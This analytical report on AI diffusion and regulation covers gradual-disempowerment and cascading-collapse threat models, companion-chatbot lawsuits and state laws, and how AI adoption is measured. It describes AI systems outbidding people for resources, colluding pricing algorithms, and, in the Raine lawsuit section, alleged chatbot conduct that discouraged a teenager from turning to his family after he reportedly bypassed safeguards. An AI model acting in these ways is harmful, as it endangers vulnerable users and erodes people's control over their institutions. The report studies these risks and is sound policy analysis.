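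One of the survey's case studies treats pricing algorithms at German petrol stations as an example of collusion. A station cannot collude alone, so the harm depends on its rivals adopting the software too. Testing the software at one station before release would not reveal the problem.

Expensive petrol is not a catastrophe, however, and human sellers also collude. The attack on Hugging Face is stronger evidence that many agents can do serious damage together, but those agents belonged to one developer. Adoption would add agents with thousands of different owners, so no single company could switch them all off. Breeden thinks it unrealistic to expect a person to approve every action an agent takes. She also said payment regulators haven't settled basic questions, including how people should authorise agents and who pays when an agent makes a mistake.

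### Institutions that stop needing people

Some researchers fear a catastrophe that involves no accident or attack. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well because people influence them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because they can't run without human work. A government that got its revenue mainly from taxes on AI companies would have less reason to look after its workers than one that depends on their taxes.

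In this account, organisations adopt AI that replaces workers and, later, managers. People gradually lose bargaining power, because a strike does little to a company that doesn't need the strikers, and households without wages have less say over what the economy produces. Competition encourages this, since companies that insist on close human oversight may lose to rivals that don't. Employing people also brings taxes and safety rules that have few equivalents for AI. People may also stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which would make employers more dependent on AI.

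Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways people could lose power to AI without any particular event setting it off. In relative disempowerment, the milder outcome, people stay comfortable but make fewer and fewer of the important decisions. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford necessities. Both could happen while economic growth looked excellent.

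Kulveit and colleagues say that people could gradually lose influence over society without any sudden jump in AI capability. This would require AI that eventually does most work better or more cheaply than people, so the risk depends on how far the frontier moves, but not on how fast. A model could pass every safety test for weapons knowledge and escape attempts and still contribute to this loss of influence.

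One reason for some doubt is that the share of American output paid to workers has stayed near 60% for over a century, through electrification and the arrival of computers. Kulveit and colleagues note this themselves, but argue that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, whereas AI may compete with people at nearly all mental work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move into supervising AI instead. People who lost their jobs could also still vote to tax AI companies and share the proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to resist, but better evidence about AI can't settle that prediction because it is about politics.

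*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. This is questionable because AI companies need customers, investors and stable institutions, and a society in serious decline might stop paying for better models.

There is little measurable evidence of this process so far. A fall in workers' share of output would be one of the clearer signs that it had begun. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that governments would have to manage much of this risk downstream, by controlling how society integrates AI and making sure people can meet their basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

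### Could smaller harms add up to a collapse?

Kasirzadeh's main example combines several of these mechanisms in an imagined 2040. Disinformation and surveillance have destroyed much of the public's trust, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and insecure household devices are everywhere. Attackers then use AI to bring down power grids on three continents. A society without this earlier damage might have recovered, but here the blackouts crash already unstable markets, riots follow, and governments too distracted to cooperate drift into war.

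The scenario depends on both frontier capability and diffusion. The attackers need a very capable model, and whether they can get one depends on proliferation. The damage depends on how deeply AI is integrated and how much trust has survived. Safeguards on models could prevent the attack, and separate backup systems could limit the damage.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Kasirzadeh that, if AI is a normal technology, gradual social harms deserve more attention than an AI takeover. But they point out that her account relies heavily on attackers, while they worry about the ordinary pursuit of profit and power. They also think gradual harms are unlikely to be existential. That may be right, but a long failure of electricity and payments in several countries would be a catastrophe even if humanity recovered.

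Kasirzadeh answers two other objections. The first is that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic does show how fast a shock can spread, but most economies recovered. The second objection is that nobody can track so many interacting harms. She sees this complexity as a reason to build better monitoring, and calls for simulations and early-warning signs. But she doesn't say what level of harm would be dangerous, so a government couldn't use her account to tell how close society was to collapse. The separate mechanisms, particularly shared suppliers, are easier to measure and so make a better basis for law.

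### Slow integration helps only if someone measures dependence

Slow integration would also slow the growth of most of these risks, but the extra time helps only if regulators know how many firms share a system. If the share of firms relying on one supplier rose from 5% to 60% over ten years and nobody tracked it, regulators would be no better prepared than when they started.

Financial regulators have more data than most, but they have only begun to measure how many firms rely on the same AI. Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025) quotes the Financial Stability Board (FSB) as finding reliance on outside suppliers and correlations between markets "particularly difficult to monitor", partly for lack of data. The FSB has since proposed 12 sound practices for how financial firms govern their AI, from the board down, according to Regulation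 Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026). A bank can manage its own model well without knowing how many rivals use the same one, so somebody has to collect that information across firms. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority have begun to do so in *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), their fourth survey of the subject.

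Officials also have to act on what they learn. Britain has a regime for supervising suppliers that are critical to its financial system, but the government had yet to use it in April 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). A minister expected the first decisions that year. Meg Hillier, chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee, said she couldn't understand the delay. The regime is well targeted because it depends on how much the financial system needs a supplier, not on how advanced the supplier's models are.

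An old model can still be dangerous. The sepsis tool that failed in hospitals did not use a frontier model, and the stock market's flash crash happened more than a decade before ChatGPT. A five-year-old model that hundreds of organisations use could be more dangerous than the newest one, because more services depend on it, attackers have had longer to study it, and many of the people who knew how to work without it have left. A legal threshold that rises with the frontier would not cover the older model. Replacing every copy at once would also be unsafe, because any flaw in the new model would affect all of those organisations at the same time.

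## Did consumer chatbots spread too fast for the law?

Consumer chatbots are a difficult case for the view that AI spreads slowly enough for institutions to adapt. People could start using ChatGPT without waiting for an organisation to rebuild a factory, retrain its staff or test the product on a small group first. If people took up chatbots faster than lawmakers could respond, and some users were seriously harmed in the meantime, slow adoption by organisations did not protect those users.

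### How fast ChatGPT grew

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The Chinese technology site IT之家 collected the company's later statements about weekly users in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). The main milestones also appear in accounts of OpenAI's events. Willison's *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (2025) records Sam Altman, the chief executive, giving the figures for 2023 and October 2025 on stage, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) includes the figure for September 2026.

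| Date | Weekly ChatGPT users |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million |
| August 2024 | 200 million |
| December 2024 | 300 million |
| March 2025 | 500 million |
| October 2025 | More than 800 million |
| February 2026 | More than 900 million |
| September 2026 | 1.2 billion |

ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom more than 100 million pay, according to the latest figures, which come from a press briefing on 2 December 2026 and are reported in Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026).

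These are the company's own counts, and it has sometimes changed the measure. In June 2026 it announced a billion monthly users, a looser standard than weekly use. A weekly count is good evidence of how many people use the product but poor evidence of how much they rely on it, because someone who asked for one recipe counts the same as someone who talked to ChatGPT for five hours a night.

### People or hours?

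The best comparison with older technologies comes from the survey behind Narayanan and Kapoor's figures on American adults. For *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) surveyed more than 10,000 people aged 18 to 64 in August and November 2024. To make the answers comparable, they copied the wording of a US government survey that had asked about computers in 1984. They counted the years since each technology reached the mass market, starting from the IBM PC in 1981 for computers, the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in 1995, and the release of ChatGPT for generative AI.

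The internet had reached 20% after two years, about half the share that generative AI reached in the same time. Generative AI was also ahead of the PC, but almost entirely because of use outside work. At work, 27% used generative AI after two years, and 25% used a computer after three. Outside work, the figures were 34% and 5%.

Free access explains much of this gap and makes it hard to interpret. In the December figures, about eleven in twelve of ChatGPT's weekly users don't pay, so being counted as a user shows less commitment than buying a PC did. But free access also matters for the law because it removes a safeguard. A child who wanted a computer needed a parent to buy it, so the parent knew it was in the house.

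The spread looks much slower when measured in work hours, although the estimates have risen since the survey's first edition. Bick and colleagues put the share of work hours assisted by AI at 1% to 5% in February 2025, and a later revision gave 1% to 7%. Only about a third of people who used AI at work did so every working day. Early in 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found that 43% of American workers used AI for their jobs, but AI use took up only 5.2% of all work hours.

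More people are using generative AI, and they are using it more heavily. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, which uses the same survey, shows that the share of adults using it rose from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026, an increase of nearly two fifths. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that the share of work hours assisted by AI rose by about half over the same period, from 4.1% to 6.3%. In *The Work Now Within Reach*, OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), wrote that people on individual plans sent about 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than in their first month. She didn't explain how the study treated people who gave up, and leaving them out would make the rise look larger.

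Some historians of technology see nothing unusual in how chatbots have spread. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026), a talk to fellow historians, called the pattern so far "totally normal, and boring even". In this account, enthusiasts show what a tool can do, others try it, and people keep it only if their own experience is good. That fits historians choosing research software well, but it is less reassuring about a lonely teenager, who may find an always-available chatbot useful and still be harmed by it.

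The survey's estimates of hours cover only paid work, and nobody under 18 took part. It therefore provides no evidence about how long children spend talking to chatbots, which is what a legislator worried about emotional reliance most needs to know.

### From companionship to the courts

A companion chatbot is one that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some products, such as Character.AI and Replika, offer characters designed for this, but people can also gradually start using general chatbots such as ChatGPT this way. The fear is that a user, particularly a child, will come to depend on the chatbot, withdraw from other people and get a dangerous response in a crisis.

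Regulators had early warning of the risks. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's maker to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. The authority used existing privacy law, so it could act without waiting for a chatbot law, but its order covered only one product in one country.

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of intense conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google, which had close business ties to the company. The companies argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to accept this argument at that stage and allowed most of the claims to continue. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with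 families in several other states. The settlements ended the cases before a jury could decide whether the chatbot was a defective product or had caused any of the deaths.

*Raine v. OpenAI* matters more to the question of diffusion because it concerns a general chatbot. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in autumn 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued in August. They allege that he came to confide in ChatGPT, that it discouraged him from turning to his family, and that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm but no one intervened. OpenAI denied responsibility in its reply that November, saying that he had bypassed its safeguards in breach of its terms and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed that month.

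If the parents' account, which remains an allegation, is broadly right, a boy went from using a chatbot for homework to depending on it dangerously in about seven months. A regulator looking at his first weeks would have classed him as a light, low-stakes user. On the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The danger may therefore be concentrated among the heaviest users, and an average would hide them.

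### How common is the harm?

AI companion use is widespread among American teenagers. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 by the children's charity Common Sense Media, found that 72% had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. About a third had used one for social interaction or relationships. But most users said they spent more time with real friends than with chatbots, so regular use doesn't necessarily mean dependence.

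Many young people also use chatbots for emotional support and find them helpful. In a *JAMA Network Open* study, McBain and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21. About 13% had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous, and more than nine in ten of those said the advice had helped. Their answers don't show that the advice was safe, but a ban that protected these users would also take away support they value, especially from those who can't easily see a therapist.

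In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about the same share showed signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to the chatbot. With 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is 1.2 million people. With 1.2 billion, it would be 1.8 million.

OpenAI's estimate measures distress among users, and it can't show how much of that distress ChatGPT caused. Many people would have suicidal thoughts even if they never used a chatbot, and some of them will mention those thoughts to one. The estimate also relies on OpenAI's own methods for spotting rare conversations, which will misread some of them. It does show that a tiny percentage of users becomes a large number when a product spreads this fast, and that a great many people in crisis were using ChatGPT every week.

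It is harder to establish whether chatbots cause harm. Researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab followed nearly 1,000 adults who used ChatGPT for four weeks in early 2025. People who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it by the end. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, but participants chose how long to spend on it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use rather than the reverse. None of these studies estimates how many young people harmed themselves because of a chatbot. Legislators acted on a few detailed cases, evidence that many children were using the products, and a plausible account of how the harm happens.

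### From mass use to the first rules

On 5 November 2025, New York became the first American state to bring a law on companion chatbots into force. Governor Kathy Hochul had signed it in May as part of the state budget. Operators must have a way to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer the user to crisis services. They must also remind users at least every three hours of continuous use that they aren't talking to a person.

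California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires chatbot operators to have a protocol for conversations about suicide. It also adds protections for users the operator knows to be children, including reminders to take a break and measures against sexual content. People harmed by a violation can sue. On the day he signed it, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept children from using many companion chatbots.

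How long legislation took depends on where the count starts. If mass use means 100 million weekly users, which ChatGPT reached by November 2023, New York's law took two years. The table gives the time from other starting points, rounded to the nearest month.

| Counting from | To New York's law | To California's law |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's release (November 2022) | 35 | 37 |
| 100 million weekly users (November 2023) | 24 | 26 |
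| Sewell Setzer's death (February 2024) | 20 | 22 |
| Garcia's lawsuit (October 2024) | 12 | 14 |

The length of the delay also depends on which law is counted. Utah's disclosure and privacy rules for mental-health chatbots took effect in May 2025, six months before New York's law. China's general rules on generative AI, in force from August 2023, already required providers to prevent children from becoming over-reliant on such services. Its rules specifically for human-like AI companions followed in July 2026, 32 months after ChatGPT reached 100 million weekly users. ChatGPT isn't officially available in China, so the 32-month figure is only a rough comparison.

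The US federal government has moved more slowly. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children. The inquiry didn't require them to change their products. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced that October, would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify users' ages. This would protect children more firmly than either state law, but adults would have to prove their age to use a chatbot.

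Lawsuits changed products sooner than statutes did. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raines sued. Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters in late November 2025, before California's law took effect. Public pressure and the threat of legislation probably contributed to these changes too, and the lawsuits were filed after people had died.

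### Did the law arrive too late?

One reading is that the law failed. ChatGPT passed 800 million weekly users a month before New York's law took effect. Almost all of them had started using it under rules written for other products, and a large but unknown number were children. The Italian order had made the risk public 33 months before New York's law took effect. The new laws were also modest. If OpenAI's account of the Raine case is right, ChatGPT repeatedly referred Adam Raine to help before he died, and a rule requiring only referrals would have required nothing more. California's law goes further by requiring operators to try to prevent the chatbot from producing content that encourages self-harm, but nobody yet knows how well this works.

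The other reading is that the law did reasonably well. Most people use chatbots lightly, for tasks where a mistake does little harm, but Narayanan and Kapoor's concern that adoption would make safety regulation harder was about consequential tasks. Courts could hear claims under ordinary product liability law as soon as families brought them. State laws followed within about three years of ChatGPT's release, whereas American states only began restricting children's use of social media in 2023, well over a decade after it became popular. Legislators writing a law in early 2023 would have had to guess which of many possible harms would matter, and their law might have blocked conversations that young people found helpful.

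The second reading is right about most users, but this harm can't be judged by the average user. If one user in a thousand is in danger, light use by the rest doesn't protect that person, and neither does slow adoption by organisations. But two years is fast for legislation, and an earlier law would have had almost no precedent. That is a reason to look to existing powers, such as the privacy law that Italy used.

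Better evidence could narrow the disagreement:

- **Hours among children.** If a small share of teenagers spend several hours a day with companion chatbots, the exposure was serious even though the average was low. Companies have these records, but a survey of adults at work can't supply them.
- **Rates of harm in comparable groups.** Researchers could compare self-harm among heavy users with that among similar young people who don't use chatbots, taking account of how lonely or depressed they were beforehand.
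- **What happened after the rules changed.** Character.AI's restriction and the state laws arrived on known dates. If crisis visits to hospital by teenagers fell more in New York than in similar states without such a law, this would suggest that an earlier rule could have prevented harm. Suicide is rare enough that the comparison would need large numbers, and teenagers might simply move to another chatbot.

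A finding that heavy use adds little risk of its own would support the second reading. It would mean the lawsuits had revealed existing distress more than a new danger, and that it was sensible to wait for evidence before passing broad restrictions.

### Is asking a chatbot for medical or legal advice consequential?

The second reading also depends on chatbots staying out of consequential tasks, but people already ask them about health and money. Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product, said in November that users had moved into these subjects over the past year, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*.

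In 2025, doctors reported in a medical journal that a 60-year-old man had gone to hospital with paranoia and hallucinations. After consulting ChatGPT, he had replaced the salt in his diet with sodium bromide, a toxic compound. The doctors hadn't seen his conversation, so they couldn't tell exactly what the chatbot had advised or whether he had misunderstood it. A search engine might have misled him too. But no hospital or insurer had decided to adopt AI in his case, and nobody checked the decision he made at home.

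Legal advice is similar when no professional is involved. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting a brief with cases ChatGPT had invented. The opposing side had looked for the cases and couldn't find them, and the court applied rules about honest filings that long predated AI. A tenant who asks a chatbot whether to sign a lease has no opponent checking the answer, and might never learn that it was wrong.

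Most of this use isn't consequential if the term requires AI to replace the professional who makes the decision, because a doctor still prescribes the drug and a judge still decides the case. Some of it already is if the term covers any use where a wrong answer could seriously harm someone who acts on it. The second definition is more useful for safety law, because bad advice can hurt a patient whether or not a hospital endorsed it. By that definition, consumer chatbots entered consequential tasks within a few years, without the testing that slows adoption in hospitals.

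That still doesn't show that chatbots make people's decisions worse overall. Someone who can't afford a lawyer may be better off with an imperfect answer than with none, and a chatbot's advice to go to hospital may save a life. A relevant test would compare what people do after asking a chatbot with what similar people do without one, including how often they delay seeing a doctor.

The answers may also matter more as chatbots begin to act on them. OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, work without waiting for a prompt. Mediasat reports that they are available on the $20-a-month plan and can, with the user's permission, sign in to websites and make purchases. The user has to confirm each payment, which is a sensible check. But the service has moved from answering questions to handling people's accounts within a few years, and that kind of change can alter the stakes for millions of existing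 customers even if no new ones join.

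## How is adoption measured, and can a regulator rely on the data?

A law that follows diffusion needs a reliable way to measure it. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to track how fast AI enters consequential tasks. The chatbot cases show that a count of users gives little information about the people most at risk.

Most of the evidence comes from statistical agencies and academics, who ask firms and workers about AI or study what they produce with it, and from AI companies, which analyse records of how customers use their products. The results vary widely. In American figures from 2026, the share of businesses using AI is a quarter, more than half, two thirds or 86%, depending on who did the counting and which businesses they included.

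### What firms report

The main official measure in the United States is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The Bureau sends it to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks, rotating through a sample of 1.2 million, and gets about 20,000 replies. In September 2023, 3.7% of firms had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. Two years later the figure was about 10%.

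In November 2025 the Census Bureau began asking firms about AI use "in any of its business functions", and the share reporting use jumped to 17.3%. It reached 25.0% in the two weeks to 1 November 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running table of the Census results by the consultant Kent Applied. Use is higher among large firms. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) gives a six-survey average to early October of 40.7% for firms with 250 or more employees and between 21% and 24% for firms with fewer than 50.

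Podnikatel.cz's *Zdvojnásobil se počet českých firem, které používají AI* reports that in the Czech Statistical Office's latest survey, 31% of Czech firms used AI to generate text, code or speech, and nearly three quarters of large firms used AI in some form. Eurostat found that 20% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025. Denmark had the highest share, at 42%.

### Why the figures differ

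Much of the variation in adoption estimates depends on whether researchers count firms or workers. Suppose 95 firms employ ten people each, five firms employ 1,000 each, and only the five large ones use AI. Then 5% of firms use AI, but 84% of workers work for a firm that does. US employment is also concentrated in large firms. Those with 250 or more employees make up under 1% of all firms but employ 56% of workers, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve.

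Allen compares the Census finding that 18% of firms used AI in late 2025 with a survey of executives, which found that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that used it. He thinks weighting by employment probably explains a considerable share of the gap. But when *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weights the Bureau's own results this way, the figure rises only to 32%. The remaining 46 points must come mostly from how the two surveys worded their questions and who answered them.

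Reported adoption can depend heavily on how the question is worded. When the Bureau changed its wording in November 2025, reported use in manufacturing rose by 7.5 percentage points, to about two and a half times its previous level, although factories can't have changed that much in a few weeks. The Bureau changed the question again in October 2026, after an executive order from President Trump, and now asks whether firms use "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". This seems to have made little difference so far, as the national figure went from 24.6% to 24.2%, then to 25.0%. The figure for health care dropped by three points, but it had moved by about as much between surveys earlier in the year, when the wording stayed the same.

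Survey results also depend on who answers. About a tenth of respondents to the Census survey don't know whether their firm uses AI. Some employees use AI without telling their managers, although Allen doubts that this still explains much of the gap. Executives may feel pressure to report AI use to look modern.

Surveys of a narrower set of firms give much higher figures. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports on a survey in which Goldman Sachs polled 2,473 graduates of its own training programme for small businesses. People who sign up for business training are probably keener than most to try new tools. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the share of small businesses using AI at 66%, according to Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses*.

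FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) measures adoption by payments rather than survey answers, and reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. The data come from Ramp, a corporate card company, so they describe only its customers. Payment records don't depend on anyone's memory, but they include unused subscriptions and leave out free tools.

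| What researchers counted | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI in any business function | Two weeks to 1 November 2026 | 25% |
| The same measure, weighted by employees | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| US workers using generative AI for their jobs | November 2025 | 41% |
| US businesses paying for an AI product | September 2026 | More than half |
| US workers whose firm uses AI, according to executives | November 2025 | 78% |
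| Small businesses in Goldman Sachs' programme | August 2026 | 86% |

All of these figures, including the 41% of workers that Allen reports, count light and heavy users alike, as do the counts of weekly ChatGPT users. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI, but that the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Despite respondents' enthusiasm for AI, only 15% of all businesses in the Goldman Sachs survey had fully integrated it into their core operations.

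For a regulator concerned with integration, the low figures are therefore probably closer to the truth than the high ones. The Census survey is best for tracking change over time because it uses a large, nationally representative sample and repeats every two weeks, but results from before and after a change in question wording are not comparable.

### Effects on work and output

Most people care about AI adoption because of how it affects their work, and so far the measured effects are small. In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. They expected larger effects over the next three years, including a 1.4% gain in productivity and a 0.7% cut in jobs. Employees expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5%.

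Denmark has some of the best evidence because researchers there can link surveys to official records of pay and hours. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) did this for 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that chatbots seemed likely to change, such as teaching, accounting and software development. Workers who used chatbots reported saving about 3% of their time. Yet two years after ChatGPT's release, the study found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, and its estimates were precise enough to rule out all but small average effects. This evidence is stronger than executives' impressions, but the data end in 2024, before companies widely used AI agents.

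AI has sped up software development, but the size of the effect depends on what researchers measure. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. Measuring only code would therefore overstate the change in what customers download. McKinsey's August 2026 survey shows a similar gap. The share of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue that were scaling up AI agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, but the share of respondents who reported any effect on profit stayed at 37%.

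Anthropic is an extreme case. By August 2026, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). Staff wrote more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts, and the company gave a smaller share of its technical jobs to junior people. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so they now build tools to monitor the agents instead. The company suggests its experience may be an early sign of what other firms will do. That may be right for software companies, but few employers have their own AI model or a staff so keen to use it.

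Counting layoffs would miss some of AI's effect on employment. Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds* reports that Anthropic's economists interviewed people at 58 of the company's American business customers. Only two companies said that AI had eliminated a role and led to someone losing their job, but about two thirds said they had hired fewer people than they otherwise would have. The researchers chose these customers for variety, so the proportions don't apply to the whole economy.

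### How companies turn conversations into statistics

OpenAI and Anthropic can see what people ask their models to do, information that no survey can provide. Both publish statistics on this, using similar methods in which employees don't read the conversations.

OpenAI and Anthropic begin by drawing a sample. For its largest published study, OpenAI worked with the Harvard economist David Deming and drew 1.58 million messages at random from more than 1.1 million conversations, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic used to sample a single week for each report of its Economic Index, but in its June 2026 report it switched to sampling some conversations every day (Anthropic, 2026).

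A model then classifies the sample. Anthropic anonymises the transcripts and has Claude answer set questions about each one, including whether the conversation was for work, personal life or study, how much freedom the user gave Claude, and whether Claude succeeded. Anthropic (2026) described this method in January. OpenAI sorts messages into three groups by whether the user wants information, wants ChatGPT to do a task, or is expressing a view or feeling.

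Next, the company matches each work task to an occupation, using a list such as O*NET, the US government's catalogue of the tasks in each job. Suppose someone asks Claude to turn clinic notes into a referral letter. The classifier might label this as work, record the output as a document, and assign the task to doctors, because they usually write such letters. Finally, the company adds up the labels and publishes the totals, leaving out small groups to protect privacy. OpenAI, for example, gives figures for a US state or similar region only if the region has enough users to meet its privacy threshold.

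Microsoft (2026) uses a simpler method to estimate the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used any generative AI product during the period. It starts from anonymised records of activity on its own platforms, rather than conversations, and adjusts them for differences between countries, such as which devices people own. The estimate covers many companies' products but doesn't show what people did with them.

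### What the records show

Anthropic calls a conversation automated if Claude completes a task with little or no input from the user. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77% of business use through its programming interface was automated, compared with about 50% of Claude app use. By February 2026 the share for business customers had fallen sharply, but the trade site PPC Land attributes the drop to a change in how workflows were classified.

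How much freedom users give an AI model may depend more on the product than on the model. In the June report, the median conversation that produced a blog post in Claude's chat app or its office tool, Cowork, took 13 rounds. In Claude Code, which people use mainly for programming, the median was a single instruction. Claude Code users still gave the model more freedom when Anthropic compared conversations that used the same model.

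Microsoft reports that fewer than 10% of the workplace interactions it analysed fully automated a task, according to Exame's *17,8% do mundo já usa IA no trabalho* (2026). This doesn't contradict Anthropic's figures, because Anthropic's index counts a request to translate a document as automated even if translation is a small part of the user's task. But a legislator who heard only one figure could badly misjudge how much work AI does alone.

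Programming is the most common use in Anthropic's records. Computing and mathematical jobs account for roughly 30% of Claude use but only 4% of American employment. ChatGPT is used more broadly. OpenAI (2026) listed content creation, health-related documentation and information retrieval among the fastest-growing workplace tasks in the first quarter of 2026.

Uptake also varies greatly by country. Microsoft estimates that 18.8% of the world's working-age people used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, up from 17.8% in the first (Infobae, *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar*, 2026). The share was 28.8% in the richer "Global North" and 16.2% in the "Global South", a slightly wider gap than in the first quarter. In March, Anthropic (2026) reported that the 20 countries with the heaviest use per person accounted for 48% of all use per person, up from 45%.

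Countries' adoption rankings depend on the measure. Denmark leads the EU in Eurostat's figures for AI use by firms. But Microsoft estimates that only 32.4% of working-age Danes use generative AI, compared with 49.6% of the French, according to Heute's *Österreich bei KI-Nutzung weltweit auf Platz 18*. Either Danish companies are ahead of Danish consumers, or one of the measures is wrong for one of the countries. A government would need to settle this before it could tell whether its country was adopting AI unusually fast.

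### What the records leave out

Each company has data only on its own customers. OpenAI's public data also exclude business accounts and Codex, its programming product, so they probably understate business and technical use, as the company acknowledges. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) describes a steady fall in the share of work messages on consumer accounts between July 2024 and December 2025. The share may have fallen because people are using ChatGPT more for personal matters, or because their employers have bought accounts that the data leave out.

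Use of open-weight models is mostly invisible, and so is most internal deployment, except for what developers choose to publish, as Anthropic did about its staff. Microsoft's estimates are also less certain for Russia, Iran and parts of China (Our World in Data, *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI*, 2026).

The classifiers also make mistakes, which cause most trouble when a use is rare, as high-stakes uses often are. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves a nurse asking about a patient's drug dose, and a classifier catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In 100,000 conversations, it would find 90 real cases and raise 999 false alarms, so more than nine in ten flagged conversations would be about something else. The same error rates would hardly affect an estimate of how many people use AI for something common, such as writing emails.

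Matching usage to occupations adds another uncertainty because the company usually doesn't know a user's job. A patient who asks what a blood test means might count towards doctors' use of AI. The age figures in OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* use self-reported ages. These are good enough for comparing countries, but a 13-year-old who claims to be 18 would appear as an adult, so the data are weakest for the minors whom companion chatbot laws aim to protect.

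Companies also have a financial interest in the results. Axios points out that a shift towards personal use could help OpenAI's new advertising business. Anthropic wants customers to believe that AI improves work, and in its June survey of about 9,700 Claude users, those who handed most work to Claude were the most optimistic about their careers. The survey left out infrequent users, and only 12% of respondents were women. Anthropic disclosed these limits, and its report on its own staff included the unflattering finding about junior jobs. The bigger problem is that outsiders can't check the conversations or the classifiers, and the company can stop publishing at any time.

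### How a regulator could use the data

Usage data can show where a regulator should look first. When OpenAI reports fast growth in health-related documentation, a health regulator has a reason to question a sample of clinics, because it can't tell from the report whether doctors or patients are responsible for the growth, or whether the documents contain mistakes. The Census results could help it choose the sample, since nursing and residential care homes use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services.

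Breakdowns like these are more useful than the national total, in which a bakery that writes adverts with AI counts the same as an insurer that rejects claims with it. In its winter 2025–26 supplement, the Bureau also asked which business functions firms use AI for and which tasks workers do with it. A question about using AI in decisions on individuals, such as hiring, credit and treatment, would be inexpensive to add and would come much closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor want to track.

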